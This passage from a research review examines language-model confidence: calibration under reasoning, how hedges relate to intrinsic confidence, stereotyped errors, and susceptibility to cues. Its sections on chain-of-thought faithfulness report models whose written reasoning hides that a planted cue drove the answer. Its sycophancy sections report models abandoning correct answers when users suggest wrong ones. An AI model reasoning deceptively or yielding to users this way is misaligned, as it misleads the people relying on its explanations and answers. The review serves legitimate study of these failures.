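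To test this, the researchers took 3,900 examples in which the predicted answer appeared in the reasoning, masked every mention of it, and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. They measured discrimination with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when confidence ranks all right answers above all wrong ones and 0 when the ranking is random. The ratio was .498 without any reasoning and .141 with the original reasoning. Masking the answer raised it to .475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to .210. Mentioning the answer therefore caused most of the drop in these examples. Length does not explain the drop, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

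Welch and colleagues also compared prompted reasoning with reasoning learned through training. The table gives the rejection ratio for three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B: one without reasoning, one prompted to reason, and one trained to reason. The yes/no rating is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Task and measure | No reasoning | Prompted | Trained |
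|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, token probability | .432 | .219 | .011 |
| Mathematics, yes/no rating | .473 | .557 | .291 |
| Mathematics, sampling agreement | .345 | .684 | .767 |
| Pet breeds, token probability | .710 | .231 | .120 |
| Pet breeds, yes/no rating | .709 | .314 | .538 |
| Pet breeds, sampling agreement | .525 | .264 | .223 |

On mathematics, token probability became almost useless in the trained model, although accuracy had risen from 63.6 to 80.3 percent. Sampling agreement improved greatly on mathematics and also improved on the tests of general knowledge and expert-level problems. On pet breeds, however, it lost more than half its value, so the researchers are too generous in calling it robust under reasoning there. Identifying a breed takes little reasoning, and accuracy on that test fell slightly.

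Checking whether a model's sampled answers agree misses errors that the model repeats, and reasoning may make such errors more common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, sampling eight answers to each problem. It reports that a model's wrong answers agree with each other more often when reasoning is on.

### When reasoning improves calibration

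These results seem to contradict *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared six reasoning models, trained to write long reasoning, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families. The models answered questions from six sets and rated their confidence on a ten-step scale. In 33 of 36 comparisons the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure. On trivia, for example, GLM-4 had an ECE of .084 and an AUROC of .675, while its reasoning counterpart had .029 and .777.

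The count of 33 probably includes at least one set of results copied by mistake. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every test, which would almost never happen with two separate models. Leaving out both sets gives 21 of 24, which is the same strong pattern from fewer models. But Qwen3 was the only model that the researchers could compare with itself, by switching thinking mode on and off, and that comparison is now uncertain.

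In their other experiments, which don't depend on those rows, the researchers edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then had the model rate its confidence again from the edited text.

| Reasoning on trivia questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .042 | .782 |
| Without the part that discusses confidence | .063 | .763 |
| Without hedges | .109 | .837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | .161 | .734 |
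| No reasoning | .150 | .689 |

Removing the passages in which the model explored alternatives or changed course harmed calibration the most. With only a straight argument for the final answer left, the model was slightly worse calibrated than with no reasoning. GPT-4.1 edited the reasoning and may have changed other things too, although the researchers checked 100 examples of each kind and found that more than 90 percent met their criteria.

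The effect did not require special training. Three examples of such reasoning in the prompt cut ordinary GLM-4's ECE on trivia from .150 to .029 and raised its AUROC from .631 to .796. Lengthening the reasoning by adding "Wait" and letting the model continue did not reliably help.

The edited text resembles Mistral's reasoning when its prior belief was strong, which was conclusive, with little discussion of alternatives. Together, the two findings suggest a loop in which high initial confidence produces one-sided reasoning, which in turn produces high stated confidence. Nobody has yet tested the whole loop in one model. Wan and colleagues did not ask for stated confidence, and Yoon and colleagues did not measure prior belief.

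Two differences explain most of the apparent conflict with Fu and colleagues. First, the studies measured confidence differently. Fu and colleagues used token probability, which rises because the reasoning has made the answer predictable. Yoon and colleagues used stated ratings, which don't have to rise with it, because a rating is a separate piece of text and can reflect doubts that came up during the reasoning. Second, Fu and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared models that all reasoned, but in different ways.

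| | Ordinary, prompted reasoning | Trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Usually worse (Fu and colleagues; Welch and colleagues) | Worse (Welch and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | No steady gain, sometimes worse (Yoon and colleagues) | Better (Yoon and colleagues) |

The lower left cell comes from a test in which Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at 11 points in their reasoning and asked for a rating each time. Ratings from the reasoning models generally became steadily better calibrated, but those from ordinary models did not, and on one set of questions they were best before any reasoning. So ordinary step-by-step reasoning does not reliably reduce overconfidence under either measure. The yes/no ratings from the vision-language models fit this explanation less well, because on mathematics they improved with prompted reasoning and got worse with trained reasoning.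 The explanation is likely but unproven, since no single experiment has compared both measures and both kinds of reasoning on the same text questions.

Training can also teach a model to use its reasoning when it rates itself. After the training described in *CALIBER*, a 30-billion-parameter model was tested on mathematics problems. Its average confidence before reasoning was .936 on problems it went on to get right and .912 on those it got wrong. After reasoning, the averages were .868 and .646, so the gap grew from about .02 to .22. But *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that giving small models more room to reason can raise their confidence more than their accuracy, though it presents this as an observation about certain trick problems, not a general law.

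Reasoning models are still overconfident. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely stated confidence below 55 percent. On a harder set of factual questions, it answered 49 percent correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of .195.

### From confidence to wording

Most people never see a confidence score. They see wording such as "probably" or "I think", so it matters whether those words follow anything inside the model. Yona and colleagues use the term faithful uncertainty for a match between the doubt a model expresses and its intrinsic confidence, which they measure by sampling:

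conf(A) = 1 − the share of repeated answers that contradict A

They compare this with decisiveness, the probability a reader would give to the claim judging only by its wording. A second language model usually estimates it. The faithfulness of a response with n claims is:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − conf|

Suppose a model writes "The target is KRAS G12D", but six of ten repeated answers contradict it, so its intrinsic confidence is .4. The unhedged wording has a decisiveness of about 1, so the faithfulness score is .4. If the model had written "It may be G12D" and readers took that to mean 50 percent, the score would be .9.

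A model that is nearly always sure could get a high average score by never hedging. To prevent this, researchers use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which averages the scores within each confidence band and then weights the bands equally. A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's confidence perfectly, and Yona and colleagues describe .5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. They report that leading models typically score between .5 and .7.

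The .5 baseline is exact only for a model that never hedges. Such a model has a faithfulness of c at confidence c, which averages to .5 over the whole range. But a model that worded every claim as a 50 percent guess would also show no link between wording and confidence, and it would score .75, because its wording would be off by .25 on average. A score of .6 or .7 therefore does not prove even a weak link, because the model could be hedging more often regardless of its confidence.

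In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from .36 to .54, and they often answered without hedging even when their repeated answers to a question disagreed. When the researchers used the best of four simple instructions to express doubt for each set of questions, the averages ranged from .50 to .62. But the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across tests was below .25 in 14 of the 16 models, and negative in five, so some of the improvement may have come from more hedging in general.

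Methods that aim at factual calibration did not solve this, and two of the three tested made it much worse. One of them, which has a model state relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, cut GPT-4o-mini's cMFG from .57 to .21 on one set of questions. Liu and colleagues' own method, also called MetaFaith, worked better. It prompts a model to reflect on how sure it is and put that into words. This improved faithfulness by up to 61 percent, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83 percent of the time.

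Perhaps models use hedges consistently but at different levels of confidence than people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence was about .8, a reader who knew this could still use the word as a signal. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (May 2026) tested this weaker standard. For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contained each hedge.

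The hedges were poor signals even of the models' own confidence. Different hedges had similar average confidence values, so "probably" and "possibly" often went with similar levels of confidence. These values also varied between tasks, partly with the difficulty of the task. Estimates of the values from one set of questions were off by .08 to .16 on new questions of the same kind, and by .12 to .29 on different sets.

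The models seemed to rank hedges in a fairly stable order across tasks, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Qwen3-32B's rank correlation between tasks was .88 with unhedged sentences included and .27 without them. For such a model, whether it hedges is more informative than which hedge it uses. Larger models used hedges more consistently but did not separate one hedge from another more clearly.

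Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. Such prompts are known to raise cMFG, but this one made the hedges even harder to tell apart by intrinsic confidence. This fits the concern that cMFG can rise because the overall amount of hedging changes.

Hedges in reasoning text are not much more reliable. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to reason makes them acknowledge uncertainty more often. These hedges often had no relation to whether the answer was right, and in other cases they were more common when the answer was wrong. A reader can treat a hedge as a warning only after finding out whether it is linked to wrong answers for that model and task.

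### Reasoning that hides its cause

Even if a model's hedges matched its confidence perfectly, they would show only how sure it is. Readers expect an explanation to give the reasons for an answer, but a model's written reasoning can leave out the reason that most influenced it.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, separated two properties that are easy to confuse. Influence is whether the reasoning changes the answer, and faithfulness, in their sense, is whether it discloses what the answer depended on. They measured influence with confidence trajectories. After each step of the reasoning, they stopped the model and recorded the probability of the answer it would eventually give:

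c_i = P(final answer | prompt, steps 1 to i)

If the model's confidence in its answer stays flat as it reasons, that suggests the answer was settled before the reasoning began, whereas rising confidence means the reasoning text moved the model toward the answer.

In their tests, ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 25 percent of cases and reasoning models in 24 percent, though the reasoning models' changes were more often corrections. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, changed their answer in 65 percent of cases. Their confidence usually started lower and often jumped near the end of the reasoning.

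To test faithfulness, the researchers added a cue to the prompt. One version read "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", with X chosen at random, and another placed the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. They then selected the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the cue.

In two small distilled models, the probability of the answer the cue suggested was often not high at first but rose as the reasoning went on. If the cue alone had decided the answer, that probability should have been high from the start. The reasoning text was therefore also leading the model toward the answer, even though it never mentioned the cue.

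This can happen because the cue influences the reasoning, which then influences the answer. The cue is in the prompt, so it affects every token the model writes, including which facts it mentions and which options it dismisses. The resulting reasoning then raises the probability of the suggested answer, as it would if the model had chosen each step for good reasons. Each step does affect the answer, but the text doesn't show what led the model to select it. The same could happen with any undisclosed influence, including a stereotype.

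*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which researchers traced such an influence inside a model. The prompt suggested that the answer to a calculation was 4. The model worked backwards from this suggestion to get an intermediate value of 0.8, which it needed to arrive at 4. In the written steps, 0.8 looked like a step toward the answer. The paper also describes cases in which the written steps contain an error but the final answer is right, so the model must have corrected the error without writing down the correction.

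The trajectories alone don't show whether reasoning is faithful. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the probability of the suggested answer stayed high from the start, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue. In those cases, the reasoning correctly identified the cause of the answer but had little influence on it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues could tell the cases apart only because they had planted the cue and knew what to look for, an advantage that readers of ordinary explanations lack.

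## Are models surer of answers that follow a social stereotype?

A model's reasoning text can leave out the influence of a stereotype, so it would help readers if stereotyped mistakes came with low confidence. If models are surer of these mistakes than of others, a confidence value will fail as a warning for the people the stereotype concerns. Researchers have found that confidence is less reliable for some groups than for others, and that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation can change both a model's answer and its confidence. Neither finding settles whether models are surer of stereotyped mistakes, because hardly anyone has compared these with other mistakes on equally hard questions.

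### Pronouns and occupations

Sabir and colleagues compared six open-weight models on three sets of sentences that link pronouns with occupations. On GenderLex, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from .076 for GPT-J-6B to .327 for Gemma-2-9B. This error also differed between male and female pronouns, but in no consistent direction. For Falcon3-7B, it was .081 when the model chose a male pronoun and .217 when it chose a female one, while for Gemma it was .330 and .204.

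On WinoBias, three other models share Gemma's pattern, in which the direction depends on how the sentences are grouped.

| ECE on WinoBias | Model chose male | Model chose female | Annotators expected male | Annotators expected female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | .150 | .179 | .206 | .508 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .179 | .249 | .197 | .559 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .438 | .156 | .067 | .895 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .259 | .121 | .130 | .596 |
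| Falcon3-7B | .160 | .138 | .215 | .502 |
| DeepSeek-8B | .255 | .182 | .158 | .606 |

Calibration is worse for male pronouns in four of the six models when sentences are grouped by the pronoun the model chose, but worse for female pronouns in all six when they are grouped by the pronoun annotators expected. Both results are consistent with models choosing "he" too often. Gemma is the most extreme case, as it was highly confident but agreed with the annotators on only about half the sentences, about the rate expected by chance. The pattern is not general, because on GenderLex, grouping by the annotators' expectations gives a larger calibration error for female pronouns in only three of the six models.

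Defaulting to "he" is a social bias, but it differs from a stereotype about occupations. This test marks the stereotyped answer as correct, so every error goes against the stereotype. It therefore cannot show whether models are too sure of stereotyped mistakes.

The sentences that Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues used to test UCerF suit this question better. GPT-4o wrote each sentence, pairing a mostly male occupation with a mostly female one, and human annotators checked them. Of the 31,756 sentences that passed, 17,624 have a clear answer that doesn't depend on the stereotype, and the rest are ambiguous. The researchers tested ten open-weight models on these two sets. The table gives results for three models on the sentences with clear answers. A lower error gap, which is the equalized odds score, or a higher UCerF indicates a fairer model.

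| | Accuracy | Error gap | UCerF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | .645 | .341 | .815 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | .851 | .238 | .749 |
| Mistral-7B | .799 | .309 | .678 |

Mistral-7B has the fourth-smallest error gap of the ten models but the worst UCerF, which the researchers attribute to high confidence in biased predictions. The published error gaps for two Llama models repeat their accuracy figures, so correct values could move Mistral down to sixth, but its UCerF would still be the worst. Pythia-1B has the best UCerF and the worst accuracy, because its confidence is low whichever pronoun the sentence contains.

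Mistral may have high confidence in all its answers. Its perplexity on the ambiguous sentences was 1.26, the lowest of the ten models, when it should have been near 2. The paper does not compare Mistral's confidence in stereotyped errors with its confidence in other errors.

The paper's closest look at individual sentences suggests the opposite. On sentences about nurses and physicians, Falcon-40B-Instruct had a hit rate of 100 percent when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 37.5 percent when it did not. In one sentence, a nurse hands "her" the medical records while the physician explains a diagnosis, so "her" must be the physician. Falcon wrongly chose the nurse, but with only 39.2 percent confidence, against 28.0 percent for the physician. When the pronoun was "him", it correctly chose the physician with 60.2 percent confidence. The stereotype changed the answer, but the mistake had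 lower confidence than the correct answer, so a confidence threshold could have caught it. A few selected sentences can't show how often this happens.

### One added sentence about a patient

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, tested whether a patient's identity affects confidence in medical answers. They took 2,364 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, each describing an adult patient. They left out questions that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion, and analysed psychiatry separately. They added a sentence such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Muslim" to each description, and compared nine models' answers with and without it. Nothing else changed, so any systematic difference comes from the added sentence.

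The researchers measured confidence through sampling agreement. Each model answered a question ten times, with the options in a new order each time:

confidence = 1 − H / ln 4

H is the entropy of the model's choices, and ln 4 is its maximum with four options. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1. If eight answers are B and two are C, H is .50 and confidence is .64.

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | OpenBioLLM-70B |
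|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original question | 89.2% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| Change with "heterosexual" | −0.80 | −1.40 | −2.65 |
| Change with "homosexual" | −1.35 | −3.05 | −7.21 |
| Brier score, original question | .07 | .12 | .10 |
| Change with "heterosexual" | −1.6% | +9.0% | +13.5% |
| Change with "homosexual" | +6.0% | +10.8% | +32.0% |
| Confidence, original question | 92.7 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
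| Change with "heterosexual" | −0.81 | +0.14 | −1.99 |
| Change with "homosexual" | −1.27 | −0.13 | −5.49 |

Changes in accuracy and confidence are in percentage points, and changes in the Brier score are relative to its original value.

Any irrelevant sentence might distract a model, so the fairest way to estimate the effect of "homosexual" is to compare it with "heterosexual". Accuracy differs between the two by 4.6 points in OpenBioLLM, a model trained for medicine, and by 1.7 points in GPT-4.1-mini, and both differences are statistically significant. In GPT-5.1, the difference in accuracy is about half a point and not significant, but the difference in Brier score is significant.

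The effect also depends on where the information appears. When the researchers moved it into the opening description ("A 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual..."), OpenBioLLM's accuracy loss fell from 7.2 to 3.5 points and GPT-4.1-mini's from 3.1 to 1.5. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" in the separate sentence made little difference, and OpenBioLLM still lost 6.4 points.

Most of the models became less confident after the insertion. Their Brier scores got worse, but a drop in accuracy can cause that by itself, so the scores aren't enough to support Testoni and Calixto's conclusion that the models should have become even less confident. AUROC and ECE distinguish the three models better. In OpenBioLLM, AUROC fell from .901 to .869 and ECE rose from .050 to .069, so its confidence became a poorer guide to whether its answers were correct. GPT-4.1-mini lost three points of accuracy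 while its confidence hardly changed, and its ECE rose from .098 to .113. In GPT-5.1, AUROC and ECE barely changed.

Religion alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Testoni and Calixto emphasise that combining religion with sexual orientation often lowered accuracy more than either alone. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, for example, lost 2.4 points with "homosexual", 1.1 with "Catholic" and 5.6 with both. But adding "Catholic" to "homosexual" lowered accuracy further in only five of the nine models, and OpenBioLLM was more accurate with both than with "homosexual" alone.

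#### A stereotyped diagnosis

The researchers also removed the answer options and had three models write their own answers. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points with "homosexual" and 0.6 with "heterosexual", a larger difference than in the multiple-choice test. Its average confidence on the original questions was about 90, but it answered only 69 percent of them correctly. A second model judged the answers and agreed with a clinician in 89 percent of the cases they both assessed.

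In one of these questions, a patient with cirrhosis had kidney failure. GPT-5.1 first correctly diagnosed hepatorenal syndrome, in which liver disease causes the kidneys to fail. After the sentence about homosexuality was added, it answered HIV-associated nephropathy, a kidney disease caused by HIV. Nothing in the description suggested HIV, and the model's confidence stayed high. A clinic that sent only low-confidence answers to a doctor would have missed the mistake.

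This combination of error, confidence and stereotype would make biased advice hard to notice. However, it is a single example, and the paper does not report how often such answers occur. In the other case it describes, Bio-Medical-Llama changed its diagnosis from osteoarthritis to gout, which has no obvious link to a stereotype about gay patients. The researchers didn't sort the new errors into stereotyped and unrelated ones, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how many diagnoses were stereotyped.

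Exam questions may exaggerate the effect. Question writers usually include details for a reason, so a model trained on many such questions may treat a mention of sexual orientation as a clue. Testoni and Calixto accept that some identities are statistically associated with certain conditions, and they did not separate the effect of these associations from prejudice. On 423 questions about psychiatry and substance use, "heterosexual" and "homosexual" had broadly similar effects, though a sample of that size could miss a small difference.

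GPT-5.1 also ran without reasoning in this study. Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, which used the same source of exam questions, listed it at 96.4 percent in April 2026, so the model can do much better than it did here. It is unknown whether its remaining mistakes would be more or less stereotyped.

### Does reasoning produce more stereotyped answers?

Most work on this question uses BBQ. In one of its ambiguous questions, a grandfather and granddaughter are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and the model must pick who was not comfortable using the phone. A small DeepSeek reasoning model wrote that the grandfather was older and so might be less familiar with smartphones, then chose him instead of the correct answer, "undetermined".

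This example comes from *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which compares two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size. The reasoning models were more accurate on ambiguous questions, scoring 90 percent against 82 in the smaller pair and 95 against 93 in the larger. The researchers conclude that reasoning improves accuracy without reducing bias, and often amplifies stereotypes. But their bias score covers only the answers that named a person. In the smaller pair, the stereotyped share of these answers was 49 percent for the reasoning model and 44 for the ordinary one, but the reasoning model named a person far less often. Multiplying each model's stereotyped share by its error rate suggests that stereotyped answers fell from about 8 to 5 percent of all answers to ambiguous questions.

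The bias scores look unreliable. For questions about race, they imply that every person Qwen2.5-32B named fitted the stereotype, while almost no one the other four models named did. The gain in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than any change in the kind of mistakes the models make.

Wu and colleagues also edited the reasoning by having GPT-4o rate each step for bias and deleting every step it rated above zero. They then gave the original or the edited reasoning to the instruction-tuned models. On questions that Qwen2.5-32B had answered correctly by itself and the DeepSeek model had got wrong, Qwen's accuracy was 16 percent with the original reasoning and 88 percent with the edited version. The original reasoning therefore led Qwen to wrong answers. But GPT-4o had the correct answer while it rated the steps, so it may have marked steps for leading to the wrong option rather than for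 bias. The paper reports no control that deleted the same number of other steps.

Newer models make few mistakes on ambiguous questions. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected 250,976 pieces of reasoning from two Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B. Error rates on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.16 to 2.28 percent, depending on the model and prompt, and 48 to 83 percent of the errors followed the stereotype. A model that picked one of the two people at random would follow the stereotype half the time, so 48 percent shows no bias toward it and 83 percent shows a strong one.

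The researchers had another model label each piece of reasoning, after checking its labels against human ones. The best predictor of a stereotyped answer was "overthinking", in which the reasoning repeatedly expresses doubt or returns to the same options more than three times. Stereotyped wrong answers made up 0.72 percent of all Qwen3 answers, but the share reached 30 percent when overthinking occurred together with either an unsupported assumption or outside knowledge about a group. Unsupported assumptions alone did not significantly predict stereotyped answers, although they mattered more in ambiguous questions. This fits the finding they attribute to *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), that bias in reasoning text does not strongly predict a biased answer.

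These results are correlational, so a difficult question could cause both the hesitation and the stereotyped answer. The researchers also did not measure confidence. Even so, the link between overthinking and stereotyped answers suggests that models are not always certain of the stereotypes they repeat. Many of these answers came after visible doubt, and the models might have reported lower confidence in them if asked.

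Ramineni and colleagues cite *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022) as evidence that simply asking a model to reason step by step increases biased answers. That paper tested older models on BBQ and two other stereotype tests. In Ramineni and colleagues' own tests, a prompt that warned Qwen3-14B about bias and told it to use only the passage cut its error rate on ambiguous questions from 1.30 to 0.16 percent. On questions where the passage did contain the answer, the same prompt raised the error rate from 11 to 29 percent, mostly because the model answered "unknown" too often.

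### Confidence that follows a persona

A stereotype can also affect the confidence value without changing the answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models from 2024 to play different people while answering science questions. In one prompt the model answered ten questions, and in another it estimated how many of the ten it could get right.

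The researchers compared each persona with the model's ordinary behaviour:

overplacement = (confidence as persona − accuracy as persona) − (confidence as itself − accuracy as itself)

Suppose a model estimates that it will get seven of ten questions right, and it gets six. When told to act as an expert, it estimates nine and still gets six. Its overplacement is (.9 − .6) − (.7 − .6), or .2. All three models gave higher estimates as an expert and lower ones as a layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same. An instruction such as "you are an expert physicist" can therefore raise the confidence a user sees without making the answers more accurate.

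Personas defined by gender and age had a similar effect in Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models were less confident when playing a woman than when playing a man, and less confident when playing someone aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than when playing someone between those ages. GPT-4o showed little difference. The findings on race are unusable because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as the most confident and its conclusion lists them among the underconfident ones.

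This is good evidence that a model's stated confidence can follow a stereotype about the persona it plays. It provides little evidence about mistakes concerning other people, because the model played the persona itself and the questions were about physics, chemistry and biology.

### Comparing stereotyped errors with other errors

Figures from Ramineni and colleagues allow a rough comparison of stereotyped and other errors, though they do not make it themselves. They had four small models answer BBQ questions eight times each and took the majority answer. A wrong answer wins the vote only if the model gives it repeatedly, so mistakes with high sampling agreement should remain after the vote more often. Subtracting stereotyped errors from all errors gives the following rates, as a percentage of all questions.

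| | Stereotyped, one answer | Stereotyped, after vote | Other errors, one answer | Other errors, after vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.64 | 2.55 | 10.91 | 7.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.27 | 4.00 | 6.28 | 6.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.82 | 16.45 | 17.54 | 14.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.36 | 12.36 | 20.37 | 15.00 |

In the two Llama models, voting removed only 2 and 7 percent of the stereotyped errors, compared with 18 and 26 percent of the other errors. In the Qwen models, it removed similar shares of both. The Llama results would fit with stereotyped errors being more consistent, and so looking more confident. But the other errors include needless answers of "unknown" and possibly replies in the wrong format, which voting may correct more easily. The two kinds of error also come from different questions, which may not be equally hard.

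A direct test would hold difficulty constant. Ambiguous BBQ questions are well suited to this, because they have two wrong answers, one that follows the stereotype and one that goes against it. The test would have four steps:

1. Ask each question several times, and again with the two people's positions swapped, so that the order in which they appear does not favour either one.
2. Record stated confidence and sampling agreement for every answer. Token probability is less useful here if the model reasons first.
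3. Sort the wrong answers by whether they follow the stereotype, and group them by how often the model gets that question wrong.
4. Within each group, subtract average confidence in the counter-stereotyped errors from average confidence in the stereotyped ones, then average the differences.

A positive result would mean that models are surer of stereotyped mistakes than of equally likely mistakes in the other direction. AUROC is also worth computing separately for each kind of error, because a user mainly needs to know whether a confidence threshold catches one kind less often. The medical questions allow a similar test if researchers label each wrong diagnosis as stereotyped or not, but GPT-5.1 made fewer than 300 multiple-choice errors in each version, and probably only a small share of them were stereotyped. BBQ has more stereotyped mistakes to test. The 125,487 Qwen3 answers that Ramineni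 and colleagues analysed contain about 900, a rate of 0.72 percent, and the main thing missing is a confidence value for each one.

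## Are models easier to sway when they are unsure?

Low confidence could also lead to bias, because a model without a firm answer may rely on whatever else is in the prompt, such as a user's guess. If so, low confidence would be a useful warning of bias. Cue bias is well suited to testing this because researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question with and without a hint.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, define a cue as a hint without real evidence, such as "I think the answer is B". A flip occurs when a model answers correctly without the cue but picks the wrong option the cue suggests when it is present. If a model gets 100 questions right and changes 30 of those answers to B after the user suggests B, its flip rate is 30 percent. A cue can also have an effect without causing a flip, for example by raising the probability of B from 10 to 40 percent.

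### Low confidence and larger shifts

The format of a question can shift a model's probabilities. In *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, Liu, Wang and He (2025) showed 2,000 images from two sets to GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, gave two true and two false descriptions of each image, and asked for a true one. They varied six features that should not matter, including the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the rotation of the image. To estimate a model's confidence without these influences, they averaged its probabilities over ten versions of each prompt. GPT-4o's probabilities shifted more when its confidence was lower, for all six features on both sets of images. The same was true of Qwen2-VL in nine of twelve comparisons. The shifts also tended to make uncertain answers look more certain than they were.

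Part of this result follows from the method. Suppose a model is certain of a true description when it comes first and certain of a false one when the order is switched. Averaged over both orders, its confidence in the true description is 50 percent. That low confidence is a result of the order bias, so it can't be the cause.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used a source that gave a false answer, which is closer to a cue. It tested eight models, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning, on 200 questions about famous and obscure subjects. In one version, the model saw its own earlier answer and then a message such as "I found a source that says the director is David Nutter". It then reasoned, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer. On obscure facts, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 38 percent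 lower odds of following the false source.

The models gave these ratings after reading the false source, so a low rating may reflect a decision to follow the source rather than earlier doubt. The ratings also varied partly with the wording of the instructions. When a prompt told the model to answer only from the document, a high rating meant confidence in the document. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, confidence had almost no correlation with following the source across all prompts, but on obscure facts without those document-only prompts, the correlation was −.587. Following a source can also be reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, so it is weaker evidence of bias than a flip.

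Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, avoided the timing problem by measuring confidence before the cue. They sampled seven models' answers to each question 50 or 100 times. They then had a user suggest a new, wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it, whether or not its first answer was right.

| Switched to the suggestion | Medical diagnosis | Medical treatment | Economics | Business |
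|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-model average, samples all agreed | 29.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% | 16.2% |
| Seven-model average, samples differed | 39.6% | 35.1% | 37.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.4, samples all agreed | 16.6% | 9.8% | 5.5% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4, samples differed | 18.1% | 16.3% | 21.9% | 29.9% |

The models switched answers more often when their samples differed, but they also gave up 10 to 29 percent of the answers on which every sample had agreed. For GPT-5.4 on medical diagnosis, certainty made almost no difference to how often it switched.

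Newer models show a similar pattern on moral questions. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had models judge 240 short stories about everyday conduct, then judge them again after a user stated the opposite view. They measured the user's effect as the rate at which judgements changed, minus the rate at which they changed without the user's statement. Across ten models, the effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where a model's 21 repeated judgements were divided than on stories where they all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten divided stories and 17.5 on the unanimous ones. The opposing opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5 for either kind of story.

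However, there were far more unanimous stories, and they contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that this opinion swayed most. A system that flagged only divided judgements would have missed that half.

### Raising confidence directly

If doubt makes a model easier to sway, raising its confidence should make it harder to sway. Gupta and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence without the cue as the gap in probability between the right option and the next best one. The gap only moderately predicted whether the cue would change a model's answer, with an average AUROC of .69 across six models, each in a base and a tuned version.

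The researchers then compared activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, again without cues, to find a confidence direction. This direction barely predicted flips, with an average AUROC of .53, and it did worse than chance in both versions of Llama. A second direction, built by comparing questions on which a model flipped with questions on which it resisted, predicted flips with an AUROC of .60 to .87. The two directions were only weakly related, with an average cosine similarity of −.17.

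In 13 combinations of model and layer, steering along the confidence direction changed the model's confidence while keeping accuracy high. In these tests, the researchers counted every answer that matched the cue, even if the model might have got the question wrong without it. As confidence rose, cued answers became less common in seven combinations and more common in six, which is about the split expected by chance.

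Two versions of Gemma-2-9B show how much the results varied. In one layer of the tuned version, steering changed confidence by up to .41 but the rate of cued answers by at most 3 percentage points. In one layer of the base version, confidence rose from .21 to .33 and cued answers fell from 70 to 55 percent, as the theory predicts. But some of the results that fit the theory may have had little to do with confidence. The researchers could compare the confidence direction with random and shuffled control directions in four settings. In three of them, a control direction changed the rate of cued answers at least as much as the confidence direction did, per unit of change in confidence.

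This is good evidence against the simple rule that more confidence means fewer flips. Other ways of making a model more confident might still reduce flips, because the experiment steered along only one kind of direction, which hardly predicted flips to begin with.

### The heads that follow cues

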